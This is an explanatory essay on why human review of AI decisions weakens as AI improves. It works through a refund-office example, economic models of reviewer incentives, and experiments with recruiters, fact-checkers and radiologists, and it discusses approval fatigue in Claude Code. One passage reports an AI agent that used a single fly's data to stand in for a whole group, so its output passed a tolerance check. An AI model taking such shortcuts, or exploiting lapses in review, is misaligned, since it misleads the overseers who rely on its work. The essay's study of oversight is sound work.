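# Human review of AI decisions at work and why it weakens as the AI gets better

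## How human review of AI decisions is arranged and what counts as failure

Many organisations let an AI system make or draft a decision and then have an employee review it. The system might propose paying an insurance claim, turning down a job applicant or changing a piece of software, and the employee approves, corrects or rejects the proposal. Developers call this keeping a "human in the loop". Lawmakers also rely on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard behind every regime for automated decisions, including Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and Article 14 of its AI Act. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that putting a person into the process does not make the oversight reliable. The doubt is greatest where the system is faster than the employee and right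 more often, and where she expects no superior to check what she approved.

The reviewer is the employee who must approve, correct or reject the system's decisions. She reports to a manager, who could re-check her work. The reviewer sees the system's decision, usually with a short justification, but she cannot know what the system overlooked unless she takes the time to open the case file. The manager typically sees totals: cases closed, average handling time, complaints, and overrides, which are decisions the reviewer rejected or changed, rightly or wrongly. An approval counts the same in these totals whether the reviewer read for three minutes or only glanced at the case.

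### A refund office

The following small example uses an invented office and invented round numbers to make the quantities easier to follow.

- An AI system decides 1,000 refund claims a day, and one reviewer signs the decisions before they go out.
- A careful check means opening the claim itself (receipt, photographs, correspondence) and judging it well enough to catch most AI errors. It takes 3 minutes, costs the reviewer €1.50 in effort and catches 80% of errors. This share is the catch rate, $q = 0.8$.
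- The AI error rate, $p$, is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong before any review. It is 2% at first and falls to 0.2% after an upgrade.
- An ordinary error costs the company €200. A rare severe one costs €20,000, for instance when the system treats a report of a smoking heater as a routine return and the company misses a dangerous product.

At the 2% rate, the system makes 20 wrong decisions a day. Careful checks on all 1,000 claims would catch 16 of these errors and miss 4. After the upgrade, the system makes 2 wrong decisions a day, and the same checks would catch 1.6 on average.

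Carefully checking all 1,000 claims would take fifty hours a day. In an eight-hour shift with no other duties, the reviewer can check 160 with care and has to sign the other 840 with less scrutiny. Suppose she picks the 160 at random and never overrides a correct decision. She then finds two or three errors a day before the upgrade and about one every four days after it. At the old error rate, she would have no overrides on roughly one day in thirteen, so a manager who saw several such days in a row would have reason to ask questions. At the new rate, she would have none on about three days in four, even though she is working as hard as before. As the system improves, the manager can therefore learn less from the override count about whether anyone is reading the files.

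Nominal review is approval without a careful check. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in language-model applications, calls this ceremonial review and contrasts it with substantive review. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that ceremonial review replaces substantive review when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough.

### Review before, during and after the act

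The refund office uses approval before the act, so nothing goes out until the reviewer signs. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, works the same way in its standard manual mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic found that people gradually stopped paying close attention to what they approved, which it calls approval fatigue. By August 2026 the company had made an automatic check the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts.

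That high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean reviewers are careless. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic notes. In the refund office, at the 2% error rate, a reviewer who managed to check every claim carefully would still approve 98.4% of them. Telling careful review from neglect requires some knowledge of how many errors there were to find.

When a person monitors an AI system as it runs, the system does not wait for approval, and the person steps in only if something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study by Anthropic, reports that experienced Claude Code users tend to move to this arrangement. They stop reviewing each action and let the agent run, but they interrupt it more often than newcomers do. Among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. Doing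 nothing counts as consent under this arrangement, so a lapse of attention leaves no trace.

Auditing reviews an AI's work after it is finished, so an audit in a refund office would find a mistaken refund only after the money had gone out. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The agent's values therefore fell within the permitted tolerance and would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers found the faulty method when they went back over the agent's steps.

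It would also be an audit if the manager of the refund office had a second person examine some of the signed claims. The audit rate, $a$, is the share of approvals re-examined in this way. If the manager only reads the daily totals, however closely, $a$ is zero.

### How a wrong decision gets signed

For example, a customer returns a coffee machine, and the AI system wrongly refuses the refund because the claim came in after the thirty-day limit. The file contains an email from the customer dated day 28, which should have counted as notice. The reviewer signs the refusal, and she may have done so for any of several reasons.

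She may have opened the file, read "claim late" at the top and looked no further. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the machine, so the term also covers a reviewer who notices the email and dismisses it.

A reviewer who knows how to check a decision, and knows that she is supposed to, may still approve it without opening the file because the last few hundred she looked at were fine and the phone was ringing. This is complacency, which means checking a system less than its risks warrant because one expects it to be right.

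In another version, she reads the email, concludes that the customer was in time, and signs the refusal anyway because she assumes the system understands the deadline rules better than she does. This is overreliance, which means accepting wrong output in the belief that the AI knows better. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, distinguish overreliance, which comes from a mistaken belief about the system's expertise, from complacency, which comes from where the employee puts her attention.

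Real reviewers will not fit neatly into these categories. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. The distinctions are still useful in practice, because showing a reviewer the system's true error rate on deadline cases might correct a mistaken belief but would not stop a ringing phone from distracting them.

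Researchers also sort the errors into two types. The refused coffee machine is an error of commission, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, she misses something the system did not flag, as when the smoking heater arrives marked as a routine return and she signs it as one. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links errors from incorrect advice to automation bias and errors from missing advice to complacency. The 2010 review attributes both types to automation bias. Because researchers use these terms differently, a count of commission and omission errors cannot by itself show why a reviewer went wrong.

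Some experimenters use a narrower measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, draws on a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, who proposed counting only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then accepted the system's wrong output. This excludes cases the person would have got wrong anyway, but it requires a record of the first judgement. A reviewer who signs without reading never forms one, so a refund office using this measure would miss much of the review that happens in name only.

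### Sensible delegation and plain inability

Not every accepted error points to a fault in the reviewer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the common habit of counting each one as over-reliance. They start from the cases where the person's own judgement $y^{H}$ and the AI's recommendation $y^{AI}$ differ, and define the reliance level as the probability that her final decision $a^{*}$ follows the AI in those cases:

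$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a^{*} = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

She over-relies if her $\gamma$ is higher than that of an ideally rational person with the same information.

Suppose a reviewer and the system disagree on 100 claims, each of which the office must either pay or refuse, and the system is right on 90. If nothing in the files helps her identify the other ten, her best policy is to follow the system every time. Ten errors go through, but she has not over-relied on it. If the files do contain the evidence, an ideal reviewer follows the system 90 times, and one who still follows it 100 times relies on it too much. A reviewer could also follow the system 90 times but reject ten correct decisions and accept the ten wrong ones. She would then get only 80 claims right, fewer than if she had always followed the system. She relies on the system to the right degree but cannot tell when it is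 wrong, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

Their framework assumes that the reviewer has her own judgement to compare with the machine's, so it is much better at describing a reviewer who reads the file and then defers to the machine than one who never reads the file.

An office can also delegate openly. The manager might look at the error rate and decide to pay refunds below €20 without review. Whether that is wise depends on what the errors and the checks cost, but it misleads nobody, because those claims carry no signature suggesting that a person examined them.

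Inability differs from complacency because a reviewer can check a claim carefully and still miss the error. If a customer says that a camera failed because of its firmware, and the system refuses the claim based on a diagnostic log, a reviewer who cannot read the log may be unable to tell whether the refusal is right, even after an hour of study. In the notation above, complacency reduces the number of claims that get a careful check, while inability reduces $q$, the share of errors that a check would find. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), written about policing, argues that general-purpose AI makes inability common. An officer using a narrow tool only has to decide whether its output makes sense in a wider context that he knows. Once the system does the analysis itself, verifying the result means repeating the work that the police brought the system in to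 do. The argument is strongest for long analytical reports. Many refund claims are easier to check than to decide from scratch, since one dated email can settle them.

### What counts as a failure of review

Review fails when the reviewer signs off on an AI error that was worth catching and that a careful check would have caught.

Each condition in the definition excludes some cases. Of the 20 errors a day at the 2% rate, even a careful check of every claim would miss 4, so those count as failures of the AI system or of the tools the office gives its reviewer. An error is worth catching if the loss it causes exceeds the cost of finding errors of its kind, including the cost of checking correct claims. Requiring a signature excludes claims that the office openly chose not to review. Where a person monitors a running system, letting it continue counts as signing. The definition also excludes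 wrong overrides, which do harm but belong among the costs of reviewing.

A failure in this sense need not be the reviewer's fault. Even at full effort on her 160 claims, she catches only two or three of the 16 catchable errors, and the other thirteen or so go out under her name every day. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to give a person control but leave them without the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to exercise it. It proposes to start by testing what the reviewer can actually do, including a minimum budget of review time for safety-critical decisions.

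Nominal review can also go on for a long time without producing a failure. If the reviewer signed all 1,000 claims without reading them, 980 of the decisions would still be right at the old error rate and 998 at the new one. She would finish by mid-morning, and her manager would see excellent totals for the day.

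## Why careful checking pays the reviewer less as the AI improves

A reviewer who opens a claim file spends effort every time, but she gains something only when she finds a mistake. Suppose she is self-interested, meaning that she weighs only her own gains and costs. A careful check costs her $c$ in effort, and catching an error is worth $B$ to her. With the AI error rate $p$ and the catch rate $q$, she checks only if

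$$p \times q \times B > c.$$

$B$ includes everything she gains from catching an error, such as a bonus, praise, satisfaction or an avoided reprimand. In the refund office, $c$ is €1.50 and $q$ is 0.8. At the 2% error rate, $B$ must exceed $1.50/(0.02 \times 0.8)$, or €93.75, and after the upgrade lowers the error rate to 0.2%, it must exceed €937.50.

A full shift of 160 careful checks costs the reviewer €240 in effort at either error rate, but catching each error takes ten times as much work at the lower rate.

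At the old error rate, the company and the reviewer could both gain if it paid her €100 for each ordinary error she caught, since such an error costs the company €200. At the new rate, she would want more than €200 per catch, so only the rare severe errors could justify paying her enough.

### A recruiter who can see when the machine is unsure

The condition above treats every case as equally likely to be wrong. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* lets the risk vary from case to case. In its model, a recruiter must hire or reject a candidate who is either good or bad. An AI system gives each candidate a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and bad ones low, and this tendency strengthens with the AI's precision, written here as $k$. The density of scores is $k s^{k-1}$ for good candidates and $k(1-s)^{k-1}$ for bad ones. At $k = 1$ both groups have the same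 distribution of scores, so the recruiter learns nothing from a score. As $k$ grows without limit, scores approach 1 for good candidates and 0 for bad ones.

If a share $\pi$ of all candidates is good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with score $s$ is good:

$$P(s) = \frac{\pi s^{k-1}}{\pi s^{k-1} + (1-\pi)(1-s)^{k-1}}.$$

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. She can follow the score without effort, or she can spend effort $C$, which lies between 0 and ½, to examine the candidate and be certain of deciding correctly. Her expected payoff is $1 - C$ if she examines the candidate and the probability that the score is right if she follows it. She therefore examines the candidate only when $P(s)$ lies between $C$ and $1-C$.

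Since $P(s)$ rises with the score, there are two thresholds, and she examines only the candidates who score between them. She rejects everyone below the lower threshold and hires everyone above the upper one without looking further. This is the same checking condition as before, with $q = B = 1$ and each candidate's own risk of error in place of the average $p$.

Greater precision has two opposing effects. It makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also puts more candidates outside the thresholds, so the recruiter examines fewer. When half the candidates are good and $C$ is 0.1, the formulas give the following values.

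| Precision $k$ | AI alone is right | Candidates she examines | Recruiter and AI together are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

As the AI improves, joint accuracy falls at first because the recruiter stops examining candidates she would have judged correctly. It recovers once the AI is so precise that following it blindly rarely leads to a mistake. Dell'Acqua calls this curve U-shaped.

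The recruiter herself is never worse off when the AI improves. The value of her correct decisions minus her effort is 0.90 per candidate at $k=1$, 0.91 at $k=2$, 0.94 at $k=3$ and 0.98 at $k=5$. The dip in accuracy hurts only an employer who cares about accuracy and doesn't do the checking.

The result depends on the assumption that effort always makes the recruiter right. She can then be perfectly accurate without the AI, so an AI that leads her to skip a file can only lower accuracy. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and adds that a fallible recruiter would produce a J-shaped curve, in which accuracy dips and then rises above its starting point.

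The size of the dip also depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose effort makes her right only 80% of the time, with everything else unchanged. Joint accuracy then starts at 80%, falls to about 79.4% when $k$ is near 1.4, and reaches 83% at $k = 2$, where the AI alone would be right 75% of the time. Joint accuracy falls a lot only if the person is almost always right when she tries. Dell'Acqua also ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption.

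Wandering attention can produce a similar fall and recovery without any deliberate choice. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, assume that a user becomes less attentive as a system needs her less often. In their invented example, a person without AI always acts herself and causes an expected harm of 10. With a moderately autonomous system, she has to step in 60% of the time and causes a harm of 20 when she does, which averages 12 and is worse than having no AI. With a highly autonomous system, she has to step in 20% of the time and causes a harm of 30 when she does, which averages 6 and is better than either alternative.

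### What it costs to pay for accuracy

An employer usually cannot see how carefully a reviewer checked a decision before signing it. It may eventually learn whether the decision was right, so it could pay her $R$ for each correct one. A careful check raises her chance of being correct by $p \times q$, so she checks only if $R \times p \times q$ exceeds €1.50. $R$ must therefore again exceed €93.75 before the upgrade and €937.50 after it.

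But she collects this sum for every correct decision, including those the AI got right without her. For 160 claims a day, the company would pay her almost €15,000 at the old error rate and almost €150,000 at the new one, for effort that costs her €240.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they describe three ways a rational company might respond, even when a person and an AI would do best together. It may delay adopting the better system, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Using an earlier model, Athey, Bryan and Gans similarly found in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an employer who wants human effort invests less in the AI's reliability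 and is more likely to leave the decision to the person.

To recover the money by cutting the reviewer's basic wage, the company would have to charge her more than €900 whenever a decision turned out wrong. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, rule this out by assuming that pay is never negative, which is realistic for most employees. They then ask whether a cleverer pay scheme could avoid the rising cost.

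In their model the reviewer chooses an effort level $e$, and a higher effort catches a larger share $q(e)$ of the AI's errors. Her final decisions are correct with probability

$$x = 1 - p + p\,q(e).$$

Their first theorem assumes that pay rises linearly with the number of correct decisions and that the reviewer is risk-neutral, meaning she values an uncertain sum at its average. Keeping her effort above any fixed minimum requires expected pay $E[W]$ of at least $K/p$, where $p$ is the AI error rate and $K$ is a constant that depends on that minimum. If the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, this bound rises tenfold. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of this theorem.

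The second theorem covers any rule under which pay depends only on which decisions were correct, possibly with some randomness added, and never falls when another decision is correct. It allows bonuses for reaching a target, for example, or rewards that rise steeply near perfection. If $\mu$ is the function that turns money into satisfaction for the reviewer, then

$$E[W] \geq \mu^{-1}\!\left(K \log \frac{1}{p}\right).$$

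The proof uses the fact that when $p$ is small, nearly all the decisions are correct anyway, so more effort raises her accuracy $x$ by only a small amount proportional to $p$. Her pay must therefore rise very steeply with accuracy to make the effort worthwhile. The rate must be at least $K/(1-x)$, which increases as accuracy approaches 100%. Adding up these rates gives the logarithm, which has no upper limit.

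The logarithm grows slowly, though, so for a risk-neutral reviewer the bound rises by a factor of only about 1.6 when the error rate drops from 2% to 0.2%. It rises faster for a reviewer who gets less satisfaction from each additional euro. Since this is a lower bound, the cheapest workable scheme might cost far more. The theorem proves that the cost has no ceiling, but not that a tenfold drop in the error rate makes every scheme ten times as expensive.

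The theorem also applies to ordinary random spot checks. Suppose the manager re-examines 5% of the signed claims and pays the reviewer for each of these that proves correct. The reviewer's effort has a one in twenty chance of affecting her pay, so the reward has to be twenty times as large. At the new error rate, the reward is €18,750 per re-examined claim, and the average cost per claim is still about €937.50. The manager avoids verifying the other 95%, but motivating the reviewer costs as much as before. The AI is almost always right about a randomly chosen claim, so she can usually pass the spot check without reading the file. Comparing her answers with those of an independent colleague has the same problem.

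In their proof, Yin and colleagues require a single pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. A company that knows $p$ and rewrites the rule after each upgrade has more options, because each rule only has to work at the current error rate. Suppose it pays a bonus only for a flawless run of 500 claims. At the 0.2% error rate, a reviewer who checks all 500 has an 82% chance of a flawless run, and one who checks none has a 37% chance. Checking them all costs her €750 in effort, so a bonus of about €1,660 is enough to make checking worthwhile. Since she earns it 82% of the time, the company pays an average of €2.72 per claim.

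If the error rate then fell to 0.02% and the run stayed at 500 claims, the bonus would have to rise to almost €10,000. The company could avoid this by lengthening the run to 5,000 claims. But it would also have to find out whether every decision in the run was right, which could mean doing the whole review a second time.

The theorem doesn't cover paying the reviewer for each error she catches, because that pay depends on what the AI proposed as well as on the final decision. At the new error rate, a careful reviewer would catch one error per 625 claims, so a bounty of €937.50 per catch would cost the company an average of only €1.50 per claim, with nothing paid when the AI is right. The company would have to verify each override before paying, or she could earn bounties by rejecting correct decisions. It would also be offering €937.50 to prevent an ordinary loss of €200. Yin and colleagues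 instead propose planting known errors in the queue, which ties the reviewer's reward to the planting rate rather than $p$.

It also helps if the reviewer can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose the two daily errors left after the upgrade occur among 50 claims she can recognise, such as those with a diagnostic log. The error rate in this group is 4%, so $B$ needs to exceed only €46.88 there. For this reason, the Wharton initiative advises companies to prefer an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over one that is equally reliable everywhere.

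### When workers hand over the task

The pay models treat $B$ as a single sum. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, break it into parts. Their worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and verify the result with some effort $s$. What she gains from verifying is

$$p\,\big[(b + \ell)\,h - C_w\big]\,\phi(s) - C_v(s).$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the share of AI errors she detects, and $C_v(s)$ is the cost of looking for them. She gains $b$ if the task succeeds and loses $\ell$ if it fails. When she detects an error, she has to redo the task at a cost of $C_w$, and she succeeds with probability $h$. The expression in square brackets corresponds to $B$.

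Catching an error is therefore worth less to the reviewer if correcting it is a nuisance. Suppose the refund office pays her €100 for each catch, but overriding the AI takes twenty minutes of correspondence. If a minute of correspondence is as much of a burden to her as a minute of checking, the override reduces the value of the reward by €10. The remaining €90 is below the €93.75 she needs at the 2% error rate, so she stops checking.

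Huang and colleagues also show that a better AI can lead a worker who calculates correctly to produce worse work. In their main numerical illustration, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. She succeeds 75% of the time on her own, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Suppose she cannot detect the AI's errors, and the effort of doing the task by hand is equivalent to a loss of 1. Delegating would save her that effort but lose her 1.4 on average, because a success is worth 14 more than a failure and the AI succeeds ten percentage points less often. She therefore does the work herself. If an upgrade raises the AI's success rate to 70%, delegating loses her only 0.7, so she hands over every task and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

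The switch is sudden because the worker's payoff in this model is a straight-line function of the share she delegates, so she prefers to delegate either everything or nothing. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) has a similar result for one class of production functions. People keep up full effort while the AI is unreliable, then cut it abruptly once reliability passes a threshold, and productivity declines. The change may be less sudden in a real office. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share delegated, the transition becomes gradual, though quality still falls. In the refund office, the company has already chosen to delegate, so the reviewer decides only how much effort to put into checking.

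Huang and colleagues apply their model to one clinician reading chest X-rays, to illustrate how it could connect to data rather than to test it. The clinician matched the expert diagnosis in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched it in 14. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time. The difference of two cases is too small to show that the AI's help did harm. The fitted values imply that the clinician put a lot of effort into verification but detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. If so, the main problem was the clinician's ability to find errors, and a higher reward for trying might have changed little.

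Employers and workers can want different amounts of effort even when they agree on how good the AI is. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the company pays for each use of the AI and the worker does not, so the company wants her to put more effort into each project than she would choose. It also still wants some effort from her at a point where she would already have stopped.

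A company might respond by giving up on careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, compare a worker who works hard and always produces good output with one who makes little effort and produces it with probability $r$. Hard work costs her $c_H$ and little effort costs $c_L$. To make hard work worthwhile, the wage for good output must be at least

$$\frac{c_H - c_L}{1 - r}.$$

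If little effort means signing whatever the AI proposes, then $1-r$ is the AI error rate, and the required wage grows as $1/p$, as in the linear theorem. Fahn and colleagues mainly study a different cause of the same problem. They assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier and excellent work only somewhat easier, which widens the gap between $c_L$ and $c_H$. The worker then gains more by settling for acceptable work, so the company has to pay her more to do excellent work.

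When workers have poor alternatives, the company may prefer to offer what Fahn and colleagues call a bad job, with low pay, little discretion and no reward for care. It may prefer this even if the careful job would create more total value, because much of that value would go to the worker as pay. The company's profits can also fall when workers start using AI tools on their own and the company has to adapt. In the refund office, the bad job would be a clerk's post with a quota of signatures.

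### Pride, fear and an unknown error rate

These models depend on rewards influencing how people treat AI advice, and there is some experimental evidence that they do. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested this with 180 people who classified images with AI help. Incentives that changed during the task reduced overreliance and improved the combined results of person and AI, while fixed incentives led people to exploit the payment rules. However, classifying images in an experiment is very different from doing a permanent job with colleagues and a professional reputation.

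Real reviewers also care about things other than pay, such as professional pride. A reviewer may be proud of catching errors, which adds to $B$, but this pride weakens as the AI improves because she has fewer errors to catch. She may also be proud of never signing a file she hasn't read. She gets that satisfaction from every check, whether or not there is an error, so it reduces her effort cost $c$. If it is worth more than €1.50 per claim to her, she will check carefully at any error rate.

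The economic models barely cover this second kind of pride. Fahn and colleagues include intrinsic motivation only as a reason for the minimum effort a worker makes without any incentive. The Wharton initiative advises managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but it gives no measurements. The checking condition can't settle the matter either, because it doesn't address how long a reviewer will keep up the habit of reading every file when the files turn out to be fine.

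Fear of doing harm is a more durable motive than the hope of a small bonus, because the harm can be very large. Suppose one AI error in a hundred is severe, like the one with the smoking heater. At the 0.2% error rate, that is one severe error in 50,000 claims. A reviewer who cared only about these errors would check every file only if they valued catching one at more than €93,750. Some people would value preventing a fire in a customer's home more than that. But the threshold was €9,375 before the upgrade, so the AI's improvement weakens this motive in the same proportion as the others.

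Fear of personal liability works in a similar way. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, users choose how much effort to put into staying attentive. Those who understand their own limits try harder when they bear a larger share of the liability. The other users do not consider the consequences of their inattention, so a larger share does not make them try harder.

The models also tend to assume that the reviewer knows $p$, and Yin and colleagues do so explicitly. A real reviewer acts on her own estimate, which may be badly out of date. If she still believes the error rate is 2% after the upgrade, a reward of €100 per catch will keep her reading files, even though the true rate is now too low for the reward to justify her effort. Dell'Acqua notes that distrust of algorithms can have unintended benefits of this sort. By contrast, workers who overestimate the AI in the model by Huang and colleagues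 delegate too much, and the quality of their work suffers in more situations.

Experience corrects one of these mistakes much better than the other. A reviewer who reads 160 files a day will soon notice that the AI has improved, because at the old error rate she would go two days without catching an error only about once in 175 times. If a faulty update then pushed the error rate back up to 2%, a reviewer who had stopped reading the files would notice no change and would keep signing off on them.

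## When human review is unnecessary and when it only seems so

A reviewer who has stopped reading the files does harm only if reading them would have improved the decisions. Her review helps when she catches an error, but it makes the outcome worse when she overturns a correct decision. As the AI gets better, she has fewer errors to catch and more chances to wrongly overturn a correct decision. Experiments with recruiters, fact-checkers and radiologists suggest that people's own mistakes can cancel much or all of the benefit of their review.

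### A test with professional recruiters

Dell'Acqua, whose model predicts that a better AI can make person and machine less accurate together, ran an early test with 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelance platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and had to decide whom to interview on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a maths test, so he knew which applicants met the standard. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

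Dell'Acqua assigned the recruiters at random to four groups. One group had no AI, and the others saw recommendations that were right every time, about 85% of the time or about 75%. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications so they could get to know the AI, and he measured the results on the other 32. He left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

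The table shows his estimated differences added to the averages of the group without AI. Clicks are the number of times a recruiter opened part of the application to read it.

| Group | AI alone is right | Recruiters are right | AI advice followed | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | – | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
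| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Clicks hardly differed between the two groups, so recruiters with the weaker AI apparently spent the extra time thinking about much the same information. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI may have slowed people down, rather than the better one making them less attentive.

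The evidence on accuracy is thinner. Recruiters were one percentage point more accurate with the weaker AI, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about half the time even if the two AIs had the same effect. Dell'Acqua's claim that people did better with the weaker AI depends on a second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it on a ten-point scale. The weaker AI added 0.29 points on that scale and the better one added 0.08, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

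Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew a different lesson from the same experiment. He read the recruiters' accuracy as 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, which agrees with Dell'Acqua's published estimates. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, over ten percentage points more often than the recruiters who used it. Collins concluded that companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

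Recruiters lost the ten points because they overturned more correct recommendations than they corrected errors. They rejected 26 of every 100 recommendations from the better AI, although only 15 were wrong. Since 74.4% of their final decisions were correct, they must have corrected just under 8 errors and overturned just over 18 correct recommendations. They rejected about 15 of every 100 recommendations even from the perfect AI, although their instructions described it as right in more than 99% of cases. Experience made this worse, as the perfect AI raised the accuracy of experienced recruiters by only 10.9 points, compared with 16.8 for less experienced ones.

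Dell'Acqua also estimated that following the better AI more often lowered performance, but the yes-or-no decisions don't support this. His estimate of the effect on those decisions is indistinguishable from zero, and a recruiter who had followed every recommendation would have been right 85% of the time.

The model's central assumption, that effort always leads to the right decision, did not hold for the recruiters. Those without AI had to judge for themselves and were still wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Higher pay and more than 20 seconds per application might have helped, but a short CV probably doesn't reveal how someone scored in a maths test. The experiment therefore tested people who were less accurate than the better AI and could not tell when it was wrong.

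Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so recruiters may have reacted to the wording more than to the numbers. He is more confident in the results on time and effort.

### Fact-checkers and radiologists

A person can be worse than an AI on average and still be better on some cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky looked for such cases in an online experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that each statement was true according to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance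 of winning $20. The researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities to match how often the statements were true, so that, for example, about 90% of those given a probability of 0.9 were true.

The participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. Where the AI gave a probability of 50%, it could do no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. Where it gave a probability above 69% or below 33%, people did worse than if they had followed it. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring says that some participants overrode the AI even when it was 95% sure.

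The participants also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. This drop in effort explains little of the lost accuracy, although it resembles the one that the economic models predict. The researchers estimate that it barely reduced the quality of what participants found out for themselves. Participants' overconfidence in their own findings was a bigger problem. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

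In a second stage, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the statements between people and the AI.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere with its estimate | 74.9% |

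People therefore added something, but only on statements where the AI was unsure. On those, seeing its estimate made no measurable difference.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how a stronger AI would change the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, was right about 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of work between people and the AI would leave people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy to 86.7%. Human involvement would then add 0.4 percentage points, based on unrounded figures, before counting the cost of people's time. This projection assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as participants in 2024 responded to GPT-4o's. The database also contains some mistakes. The researchers examined 20 of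 Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

The participants were amateurs, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. They used the pooled judgement of five experienced specialists as the standard, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The AI came closer to the standard than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average and made them about 4% slower.

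The radiologists did take the AI into account, as their own estimates moved towards its predictions. Those predictions improved their judgement when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened it when the AI was unsure. The researchers found two errors behind this. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own impressions, and they treated its prediction as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

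The radiologists did have one advantage over the AI, which saw only the image. For some assessments they also received the patient's clinical history, and this brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' judgement. A refund reviewer has a similar advantage if she can see emails or photographs that the AI never received, but her agreement adds less if she and the AI read the same file.

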